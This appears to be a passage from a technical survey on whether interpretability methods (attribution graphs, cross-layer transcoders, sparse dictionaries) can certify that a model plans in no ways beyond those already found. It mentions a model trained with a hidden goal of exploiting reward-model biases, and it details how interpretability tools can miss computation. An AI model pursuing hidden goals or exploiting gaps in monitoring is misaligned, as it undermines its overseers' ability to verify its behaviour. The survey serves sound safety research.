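# Completeness of mechanistic accounts of planning inside large models

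## What a complete account of planning would have to show

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain trained neural networks by describing the computations inside them. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights, billions of them in a large model, until its outputs are good. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so researchers have to reconstruct it. In some networks they have found procedures that resemble planning. A language model produces text one piece at a time, but some models internally represent a word before writing it, and that representation changes the words leading up to it. The best-known example comes from a model completing rhyming couplets.

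Finding one way that a network plans does not rule out others. The network might plan in a second way on the same prompt, or in a different way on prompts that nobody has tried, and the tools might miss either. This matters when an engineer chooses between training one large network to search for planners later and building the planner as a separate, explicit component, which supposedly guarantees that planning happens nowhere else. That guarantee may be a good reason to prefer the explicit planner, but it would be a weak one if inspection could certify the same thing about a learned planner.

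### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The software running the model picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

At each token position, the network keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer, multiplying it by a fixed matrix gives a score for each possible next token. In between, attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLP (multi-layer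 perceptron) layers process the information at each position using simple units called neurons. A plan would have to be a pattern in these vectors that is present before the planned word appears.

If every neuron responded to a single concept, a researcher could go through the neurons one by one and look for such patterns. Some neurons in image-recognition networks do behave that way. In language models most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a likely reason. They treat a feature, roughly a property that the network represents, as a direction in the network's activity. The activity is then a weighted sum,

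h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. A space of five dimensions has room for only five directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for more if the angles may be slightly off. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze 20 features through 5 dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were present all the time, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, the networks packed in extra ones at imperfect angles and tolerated some interference between them. This packing is superposition, and it extends to computation as well as storage: other toy networks in the same work learned to approximate the absolute value of more features than they had neurons.

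As Elhage and colleagues stress, it is uncertain how far results from toy models carry over to large ones. If large models do something similar, their units of meaning are directions in their activity, which inspecting single neurons will not reveal. Researchers have to estimate these directions, usually by training a sparse dictionary, a second network that rewrites the activity as a sum of a few learned features.

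### When a future word counts as a plan

A network plans when it uses an internal representation of a future output or state to choose what comes before it. Lookahead is a looser notion: the network computes with representations of future moves or tokens before it produces them, whether or not those representations shape the steps in between. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) turn the stricter notion into two testable conditions for a model that has read n tokens and internally represents some word or concept t.

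- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output t at a later position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to output a context that licenses t, that is, intermediate words that make t fit when it arrives.

One simple example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and the model has to output the article first. "An" is right only because of the noun that follows it, so if the model uses an internal representation of "accountant" to produce "an", a later word has determined an earlier one.

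When a model completes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may well have a representation of Austin already at the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from outputting "Austin" two tokens later. That would satisfy the forward condition. But predicting the word in between, "is", doesn't require knowing which city is the capital. Unless the Austin representation helps to cause the "is", the model has retrieved a fact early and kept it, which is not backward planning.

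Much of the earlier work used a weaker test than either condition. Researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's activity, and treated its success at predicting a future token as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen give two counterexamples, a model that always outputs the same token and one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict many of these models' future tokens, though neither task requires a plan. A probe can also detect information that the network never uses. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives an example from vision. If a layer has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, a probe can find a "dog head detector" there, even though the network doesn't build one until the next layer.

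Other papers define planning differently. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) requires internal representations of future outputs that causally shape generation, and distinguishes evidence that information is present from evidence that the model uses it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) defines planning much more broadly, as the organisation of intermediate computations in support of coherent long-range text. Under that definition, a network could plan without any single representation of a future word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives the most formal definition of the three. It requires a feature in a sparse dictionary whose direction, when projected onto the vocabulary, ranks the future token among the top K. Steering against that feature must also, among other things, change the next token.

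The differences between these definitions matter much more for ruling out planners than for finding them. If planning is defined as involving a feature in the dictionary, then anything the dictionary has missed cannot count as planning, and the claim that "the model does no other planning" becomes partly true by definition. Hanna and Ameisen also use learned features in their experiments, but their two conditions apply to any internal representation, so they allow for a planner that the dictionary has missed.

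### Three claims about a mechanism

Researchers who have described a mechanism in a model and shown that it meets both conditions might make any of three claims about it.

- **Sufficiency:** the mechanism is enough, by itself, to produce the behaviour.
- **Coverage:** the description accounts for most of the computation that the network performs on the prompts studied.
- **Exclusivity:** nothing else in the network plans.

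A small invented network shows how these can differ. Before a noun, it outputs either "a" or "an", whichever scores higher. "A" is more common and starts with 2 points. The researchers know about path P, which contains a representation of "accountant" and adds 3 points to "an". They don't know about path Q, which adds 4 points to "an" and contains a second representation of "accountant" in a form their tools do not detect. Both paths later promote the noun itself, so both are part of the network's planning.

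| State of the network | Score of "a" | Score of "an" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 7 | an |
| Q removed | 2 | 3 | an |
| P removed | 2 | 4 | an |
| P changed from "accountant" to "banker" | 5 | 4 | a |

With Q gone, P still gets the article right, so sufficiency holds. Coverage fails even for this one choice, because P supplies only 3 of the 7 points for "an", and exclusivity fails because Q plans too. In the last row, changing the plan in P flips the output. This shows that P is a planner, but not that it is the only one, as people tend to conclude from such results, because they would see the same flip if Q did not exist.

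In the third row, removing P leaves the output unchanged, and a careful experimenter would ask why. But suppose that Q is active only on legal documents and the researchers test everyday sentences. On every prompt they try, removing P breaks the behaviour and P supplies all the points for "an". Sufficiency holds and the planning part of the computation is fully covered, but exclusivity is still false. Exclusivity can also be true when coverage is low, since a description may cover a tenth of what a network does while the other nine tenths handle spelling and grammar and contain no planning. Coverage is relevant to exclusivity because an unknown planner would be in the unexplained computation, but neither claim follows from the other.

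Parallel paths also occur in real models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They traced a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, along with a shortcut to the answer that does not depend on the Texas step. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model output "Sacramento". The Texas step therefore has a strong influence on the answer, even though the model also has the shortcut. This is two-step recall and not planning, but a successful intervention on a planning feature would likewise not rule out a parallel path. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs and say that even the successful ones capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

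There is also some direct reason to expect one model to contain several planners. Hanna and Ameisen conclude from experiments on Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, that models learn to plan piecemeal. Choosing an article and completing a couplet involve different mechanisms, and a model can learn to plan for one task but not the other. Their circuit analysis covers only small models, up to 14 billion parameters, so planning may turn out to be more unified in larger ones. On present evidence, though, finding one planner in a model is a poor reason to think it is the only one.

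### From one planner to no others

The claim that a model has a planning mechanism is an existence claim, so one well-tested example of a mechanism that plans on some input is enough to establish it. Exclusivity is a universal claim, because it requires that every mechanism that plans on any input has already been described. Finding one new planning mechanism would refute it, but testing any number of inputs without finding one would not prove it.

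A complete account would have to cover every mechanism on every prompt, and both requirements are difficult to meet. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of only 20 tokens, which is too many to test. The mechanisms are harder in one respect, because training a network doesn't produce a list of its parts. Superposition makes neurons the wrong parts to list, even though they are easy to count.

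In a discussion of strategy in their 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues ask how anyone could become confident that a model will never deliberately deceive people. They suggest identifying and enumerating all of its features. This would provide "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation", which researchers could use to argue that certain kinds of circuit do not exist. It might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for. Olah restated the aim a year later. He points out that machine learning normally deals with average performance over a distribution of inputs, whereas "a model will never lie" is a claim about the worst case, including inputs unlike those in training. He suggests, in what he calls a "vague, highly speculative idea", that a complete set of features might give researchers something finite to go through in place of all possible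 behaviour.

Even a complete list of a model's features would leave work to do, as Elhage and colleagues say in a footnote. A model that represents the world will have features for deception, because the world contains deception, so the useful statement would be that those features take no part in certain circuits. The difficulty is greater for planning, because Hanna and Ameisen found that the features that carry a plan appear to be ordinary word features, which are also active when the model isn't planning. A complete list for their model would include "accountant" and perhaps no feature for planning. Learning whether "accountant" ever influences an earlier word requires tracing its connections, whose effects differ between inputs.

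A more basic objection is that the catalogue may not cover the whole network. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that networks represent many concepts as directions but denies that this shows the entire computation consists of such concepts. A network might follow the rule for how a knight moves in chess through a collection of circuits and heuristics, without any feature for the rule. It might also have internal variables that, like a loop counter in a program, have a clear role in the procedure but correspond to nothing in the input or output, so that someone who looked at the variable alone could not label it. The essay argues from examples and reports no measurements of a network, so it shows only that enumeration could fail in this way. But one would expect a planner to contain bookkeeping of this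 sort, such as a record of how far ahead a search has gone.

Researchers now disagree about whether the universal aim is worth pursuing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written the same month by an OpenAI researcher in a personal capacity, defends full understanding as a goal. It holds that a circuit should be necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and one test is to replace everything outside the circuit with average activity and check that the behaviour survives. In the invented network above, P passes the test for sufficiency, and testing for necessity reveals Q whenever Q is active. Neither test detects Q if it is inactive on the prompts used. The essay concedes that full understanding has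 no watertight definition and that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest available measures. One commenter objects that answering even a single question about a network perfectly requires an argument that no hidden structure anywhere in the system invalidates the answer.

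## What attribution graphs found in a rhyming model, and how much they left out

The couplet example comes from a pair of papers that Anthropic published on the same day in March 2025. Lindsey and colleagues present the case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and measures how well it works, mostly on a small 18-layer research model. *Circuit Tracing* matters as much as the case studies for judging an exclusivity claim, because it contains most of the evidence on what the method misses.

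### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

The first step is to train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. At layer ℓ the feature activations are

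a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

where x(ℓ) is the residual stream, E(ℓ) is a matrix of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. The transcoder's estimate of the true MLP output y(ℓ) adds up contributions from the features at this layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Training adjusts E and D to reduce two penalties. One is the squared gap between ŷ and y, summed over layers. The other rises with the number and strength of active features, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active at each token.

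The second step is to run the original model and overwrite the output of each MLP layer with ŷ. This gives a replacement model, in which features stand in for the MLP neurons and the attention layers work as before. Errors build up because each layer receives input that earlier approximations have distorted. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

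The copy disagrees with the original half the time, so the researchers build a corrected copy, called the local replacement model, for each prompt they want to study. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns (the weights that set how much each position draws on each earlier one), the factors it uses to rescale its activity, and the gap y − ŷ at every layer and position. In the local replacement model, they hold the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed and add the gaps back in as constants. This makes its output on that one prompt identical to the original's. Because the correction guarantees this, the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

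With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear, and the researchers can draw the effects as a graph. An attribution graph covers one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens (the vectors the model starts from), the active features, the candidate output tokens and the error nodes, each of which carries the gap at one layer and position. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

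A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is its effect per unit of activity:

w(s→t) = Σ D(s,ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) E(t)

The sum runs over the layers ℓ from the source's layer to the one before the target's. D(s,ℓ) is the vector that the source adds at layer ℓ. The matrix J(ℓ→t) carries this vector along the residual stream, and through the fixed attention heads, to the target's layer and position. E(t) is the direction that the target reads. If a feature has an activation of 4 and an effect of 0.5 per unit on a later feature, the edge between them has a weight of 2. The sum of all the edges into the later feature is its activation before the threshold applies. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backwards ends when it reaches one.

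Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output, which typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Researchers then label the remaining features from examples of text that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. The finished diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by changing the grouped features in that model and checking whether the effects match the diagram.

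### A line that ends in "rabbit"

The prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and supplies the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku completes it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" traces the word back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise the line and combine rhyme with meaning only at the last word. Features on "it" activate features for rhyming words, which activate features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features connect to features at the end of the second line that promote the token "rabbit".

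This is forward planning. The evidence for backward planning comes from a second graph, which the researchers traced back from the word "like". The same "rabbit" features at the line break promote a group of features that are active before comparisons, and these help produce "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They also intervened at other positions, but the last word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

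They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the injected word. One poem's second line was about a peaceful night, and with "green" injected it became "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the "rabbit" lines printed as successes ends in "hare". The feature may represent the animal more than the word, or the 70% may include some near misses.

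The change to "habit" is good evidence because a new line of verse is far downstream of the intervention. If feature A feeds directly into feature B, suppressing A reduces B almost automatically because of how the intervention works. Ameisen and colleagues point out that only the indirect effects really test the graph. But the 70% measures how well the researchers could steer the model, not how often Haiku plans when left alone, since an injected word could take over a line that the model would otherwise have improvised.

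To change an output, Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values, and to inject features at well above their usual levels. If a group of features carried a whole mechanism, setting them to zero should be enough to disable it. The researchers suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms only partly, even where the features play the expected roles.

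Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that either the transcoder lacks features for some planned words or the model doesn't always plan, but they could not tell which. The first explanation is plausible. In a separate test, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had several narrower features instead. Failing to find a planned-word feature is therefore only weak evidence that the model did not plan.

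Haiku worked backwards in another of the paper's studies, not just in the couplet. It had a target answer to a problem too hard for it, and it made up the value of an intermediate step so that its written reasoning would arrive at that answer. Someone who had studied only poems and taken the line-break circuit to be "Haiku's planner" would have missed this.

### Scoring a graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph runs through features and how much comes from error nodes. For both, they replace every edge weight with its absolute value and scale the weights of the edges into each node to add up to 1. The weight of a path is then the product of its edge weights.

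- **Replacement score:** the share of all path weight reaching the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through features.
- **Completeness score:** the share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over all the nodes that have inputs, with more weight for nodes that have more influence on the output.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write these out as formulas. If A is now the matrix of scaled edges, then B = A + A² + A³ + … gives the total influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length. For an output t,

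replacement = Σ B(t,e), summed over the token embeddings e

completeness = Σ B(t,v) f(v) / Σ B(t,v), summed over the nodes v that have inputs

where f(v) is the share of v's input that does not come from error, and the output itself counts with a weight of 1.

Take a graph with one input token, one feature and one output. The output draws 0.8 of its input from the feature and 0.2 from an error node. The feature draws 0.75 from the input token and 0.25 from another error node. The only path without error runs from token to feature to output, so

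replacement = 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60

For completeness, the output has weight 1 and is 0.8 free of error. The feature has weight 0.8, which is its influence on the output, and is 0.75 free of error:

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) = 1.4 / 1.8 ≈ 0.78

The replacement score counts 60% of the graph as explained, and the completeness score counts 78%. The replacement score is lower because it excludes a whole path if there is an error anywhere along it, while the completeness score credits each node separately.

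Ameisen and colleagues publish an example with almost the same values, a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. These scores describe one graph, for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". They do not apply to Haiku or the poems.

The same prompt shows how much the scores depend on the choice of dictionary. With ordinary transcoders, each of which writes only to its own layer, completeness was 0.78 but replacement was 0.37. Path length probably explains most of the difference. If each step is 80% free of error, a path of n steps keeps 0.8ⁿ of its weight. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary ones. Those lengths give 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, which are close to the published replacement scores, although the estimate is crude and mixes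 two prompts.

Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not be the paths that the model uses. For an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, the ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at the first layer. The ordinary graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another, which the cross-layer graph did not show. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is wrong to omit it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates the problem in a small Boolean network whose true circuit was known. The transcoder turned a circuit of several steps into a sum of one-step circuits that produced the same behaviour. This is a particular worry for research on planning, which tries to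 find the intermediate steps.

Later scores are similar or higher. Zhuo and colleagues tested four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, averaging over 100 prompts. The best had a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for building these graphs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for two smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The models, prompts and numbers of active features differ between these studies, so the higher scores don't show that the method now explains more of a model than it did in 2025.

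The scores also don't simply track how well a dictionary reproduces the model. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, the transcoder with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. They attribute this to its larger number of active features, 452 per token against 360 for the best one, which gives influence more paths through features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a similar result for multi-turn conversations, where a dictionary with slightly larger error per token had better graph scores.

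The scores measure how much influence avoids the error nodes, not whether anyone understands the features it passes through. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs out of the model's own neurons. In the extreme case where every neuron is included, no error is left over and the replacement score is exactly 1.0. But most of these neurons have no single meaning, so the original difficulty of interpreting them remains.

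Taking absolute values can also hide how much an error node matters. Suppose a feature receives +10 from one source, −9 from another and +1 from an error node. The absolute values add up to 20, of which the error node contributes 1, so the feature counts as 95% explained. But the actual inputs add up to only 2, and without the error node they would add up to 1. If the feature needed 1.5 to become active, it would be active only because of the error node.

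### Percentages of different things

The papers give several other figures, but these have different denominators and come from two different models, so none of them can be read as the fraction of the model that researchers understand.

| Figure | Model | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18-layer | Test prompts on which the uncorrected replacement model picks the same next token |
| 0.61 | 18-layer | Path weight that avoids error nodes, on one prompt |
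| 0.80 | 18-layer | Weighted average share of node input that avoids error nodes, on the same prompt |
| About a quarter | Haiku | Prompts on which the researchers felt that the graph gave satisfying insight |
| About half | Haiku | Poems in which they found planned-word features |
| 70% | Haiku | Cases in which the line ended with the injected word, in 25 poems |

The 50% in the first row comes from the harshest test of a transcoder, because one bad error anywhere can change the output. A replacement model could also pass this test by reaching the same token through a different mechanism. The "quarter" is a judgement by the people who built the method, who say it is hard to quantify precisely. A prompt with a good replacement score could easily fall outside that quarter if its features were hard to label or if the graph didn't represent the interesting step. Lindsey and colleagues chose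 their published cases from the successes and call them a biased sample.

Multiplying the figures together would be a mistake as well. A quarter of prompts times 0.61 of path weight isn't 15% of anything.

None of the figures includes what pruning removes. For one acronym prompt, counting the removed nodes as error gave a completeness score of 0.87 after light pruning (236 nodes left), 0.70 at the default setting (55 nodes) and 0.58 at a stricter one (27 nodes). The diagrams in the papers are smaller still, because they omit parts that the authors consider necessary but boring, such as features that register that a prompt is about mathematics. Hanna and Ameisen, who used transcoder graphs to study planning in open models, traced connections only for the 7,500 most influential features on each prompt. These omissions are sensible when looking for the main mechanism, but showing that there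 is no other would require checking the weaker paths they discard, where a second planner could be.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the local replacement model responds to changes in its internal activity as the original does. They made the same change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over further layers. The sizes of the effects diverged much more than their directions, and replacement models with larger dictionaries did slightly worse.

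The graphs did better at predicting the effect of removing a feature. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The authors conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate at a coarse level, with predictions that are good a few layers downstream but much worse after many layers. The predictions would therefore be least reliable for a long chain of planning steps.

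### Attention patterns and inactive features

A graph with no error nodes could still omit the most important part of a computation, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. An attention head determines which earlier positions to read from and copies information from them. The graph includes the copying but doesn't explain the choice of positions. The method doesn't count this omission as an error, so it lowers neither score.

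The clearest example is a multiple-choice question. The prompt asks in what year World War II ended, offers 1776 as option A, 1945 as option B and 1865 as option C, and leaves Haiku to fill in the letter. The attribution graph shows that the model answers "B" because of features that are active on the letter B in the prompt. This is correct but unhelpful, because it doesn't explain why the model read from option B rather than A or C. That selection happens in the attention pattern, which the graph doesn't explain. By looking outside the graph, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that are active on the correct answer and showed by intervention that they play a crucial role, but could only conjecture how the model uses them.

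*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the method to attention. An attention score depends on two positions, the one doing the reading (the query) and the one it might read from (the key). If x and z are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, the score is xᵀWz for a fixed matrix W. Writing each vector as a sum of features plus an error turns the score into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, plus some terms for error and constant offsets. Researchers can then sort the pairs by size to see which contributed most to the score. They also compute how much each attention head contributed to each edge in the graph.

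On the multiple-choice prompt, the heads that matter generally tend to attend to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers checked this by suppressing those features on option B and injecting them on A or C. But when they tried to find out how the model had identified 1945 as correct, error nodes hid the inputs from other positions. The extension therefore explained how the model picks the option it has marked as correct, but not how it marks that option.

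Kamath and colleagues' method for explaining attention has its own limitations. Two positions with 200 active features each give 40,000 feature pairs. The method doesn't automatically show why a head ignored other positions, which can matter because positions compete for attention. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues also replaced transcoders with dictionaries of the residual stream, so effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

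Other groups have tried to make attention easier to interpret. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces each attention layer with a much larger set of simple heads, only a few of which are active at each token. Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring features, can now generate attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine these heads with transcoders. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which heads match queries with keys into a few interpretable components. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to a model that also accepts images, and replaces only the MLP layers, as the original method did.

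The original method's "rabbit" graph can show information passing from the line break to later positions, but not why those positions attend to the line break. If a plan worked mainly by redirecting attention, for example by making the model attend to some words of the first line and not others, the 2025 graphs would show which words the model read but not the plan that directed it to them.

Attribution graphs can also miss computations that consist of switching a feature off, because they include only features that are active on the prompt, a few hundred per token out of tens of millions. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answers because its "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph omits them unless a researcher already suspects them and adds them by hand. Lindsey and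 colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, on which the features were active.

A planner could easily depend on suppression too. Choosing how to end a line involves rejecting words as well as proposing them, and the graph would omit any word that the model suppresses completely, along with the connections that suppressed it. Comparing pairs of prompts helps find suppressed features when a researcher can guess what to vary. Ameisen and colleagues would like a method that doesn't require a guess, and suggest looking for features that become active when another feature is removed.

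### Several paths to the same output

The graphs also provide more direct evidence about exclusivity, since Lindsey and colleagues report that almost every prompt they investigated involved several mechanisms working in parallel. When Haiku completes a sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, one path runs from Jordan to basketball and another from the word "sport" to sports in general. When it adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum and another computes its last digit, 5. Even the "rabbit" graph contains more than the plan, including groups of features that promote sounds within possible rhymes, such as the "ab" shared by "grab" and "rabbit".

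The two parallel paths in the addition example do separate parts of one calculation, and neither would give the right answer alone. The two parallel paths in the basketball example both make the same word more likely. A second path would count as another planner only if it also used a future word to shape the words before it, and the authors don't report such a path in the couplet.

One of their cases shows how a successful intervention can mislead. The model had been specially trained to have a hidden goal of satisfying the known biases of a reward model, a network that scores answers during training. One of these biases favored chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph contained a weak path to this answer from features for reward-model biases. Stronger paths ran from ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs,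 and did not involve the bias features. The researchers think that, in addition to the general goal, training had built in a direct habit of mentioning chocolate. Yet when they suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables". As with path P in the invented network, this change gave no information about the other paths.

Some parallel paths become active only when another one fails. Kamath and colleagues encountered this with a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". To stop the model from doing so, they had to interfere with between 3% and 10% of its attention heads. When they prevented the remaining heads from changing what they attended to, interfering with fewer than half as many was enough. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to. An attribution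 graph of the undisturbed model would not show that second head's role. If the "rabbit" plan has a similar backup, the graph would omit it too, and the graph's scores would be no lower for the omission.

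## What sparse dictionaries fail to reconstruct

The activity that error nodes carry could include a second planner, so any claim that an identified planner is the only one depends on how much activity is missing, what it contains and whether the network uses it. Most research on these questions concerns sparse autoencoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to reproduce the activity they read. Transcoders have nearly the same training objective.

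### How large the error is

If x is the network's activity and x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction, the simplest training objective is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

where aᵢ ≥ 0 is the activation of feature i. The first term is the reconstruction loss, the second is the sparsity loss, and λ sets how much error the training accepts in exchange for fewer active features. Ameisen and colleagues replace the second term with

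λ Σ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where Dᵢ collects everything that feature i writes and c is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature costs hardly more than a moderately active one, and the sum comes close to counting the active features. Some designs, known as TopK, drop the sparsity term and simply keep the k most active features.

To compare dictionaries, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, divide the squared error by the error of always guessing the average activity x̄:

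normalised error = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

The normalised error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that is no better than predicting the average. Subtracting it from 1 gives the explained variance. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error, averaged over layers, of 21.7% for their 30-million-feature Haiku transcoder and about 11.5% for the 18-layer model's 10-million-feature transcoder, which has an average of 88 features active per token.

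Suppose that some activity, measured from its average, has three perpendicular parts that make up 78.3%, 16.7% and 5% of its squared length. A dictionary that reproduces the first part exactly and misses the other two has an error of 21.7%, the same as the Haiku transcoder. If the activity has a length of 10, the parts have lengths of about 8.8, 4.1 and 2.2. Suppose also that a later neuron, which promotes "an", reads the first part with a weight of 0.1 and the third with a weight of 2. The first part then adds about 0.9 to the neuron's input, and the third adds about 4.5. The smallest part could therefore carry the plan for "accountant" and determine the article, and the error would still be 21.7%.

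The Haiku transcoder's error could be concentrated like this, or it could consist of slight inaccuracies in every direction, with no concept missing entirely. The published percentage is consistent with either possibility.

### Small errors with large effects

Changes of the same size can have very different effects on a real network. *Features that Make a Difference*, a 2024 paper on using gradients to train dictionaries, found only a weak correlation between the size of a random change to an MLP layer's output and its effect on the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The effect varied by up to a factor of a thousand depending on the direction of the change. Squared error weights errors equally in every direction.

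Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-feature dictionary on GPT-4's residual stream, about five sixths of the way through the network. When they replaced the real activity with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% as much compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on the metric researchers usually quote, which compares this rise in loss with the much larger rise from setting the activity to zero. For example, if zeroing raises the loss by 10 points and the reconstruction raises it by 0.18, the score is 98.2%, although 0.18 points may be a large loss of ability.

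Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens provides the clearest example of a small component with a large effect. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in a layer's activity that best predicts, on average over many contexts, whether the model will produce that token now or later. A planned word would plausibly lie along such a direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a test in which researchers split the model's vectors for various concepts into a part made from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance, but when they swapped it for another concept's lens part, that concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did this in 5% of trials. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language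 Models* also reports that a model with these lens components suppressed still writes fluently but struggles with complex internal reasoning.

This shows that a part of the activity as small as the 5% in the invented example can control what a model outputs. But according to the survey, nobody has reported whether a dictionary's reconstruction preserves the components in question, so we can't conclude that dictionaries miss them.

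Dictionaries can also use many features to represent activity that hardly affects the model's output. The survey describes one that used 593 features to represent the direction with the highest variance at its layer. Randomising that direction after the first token had no functional effect. A dictionary trained partly to preserve the model's output used two features for it.

### Noise or structure

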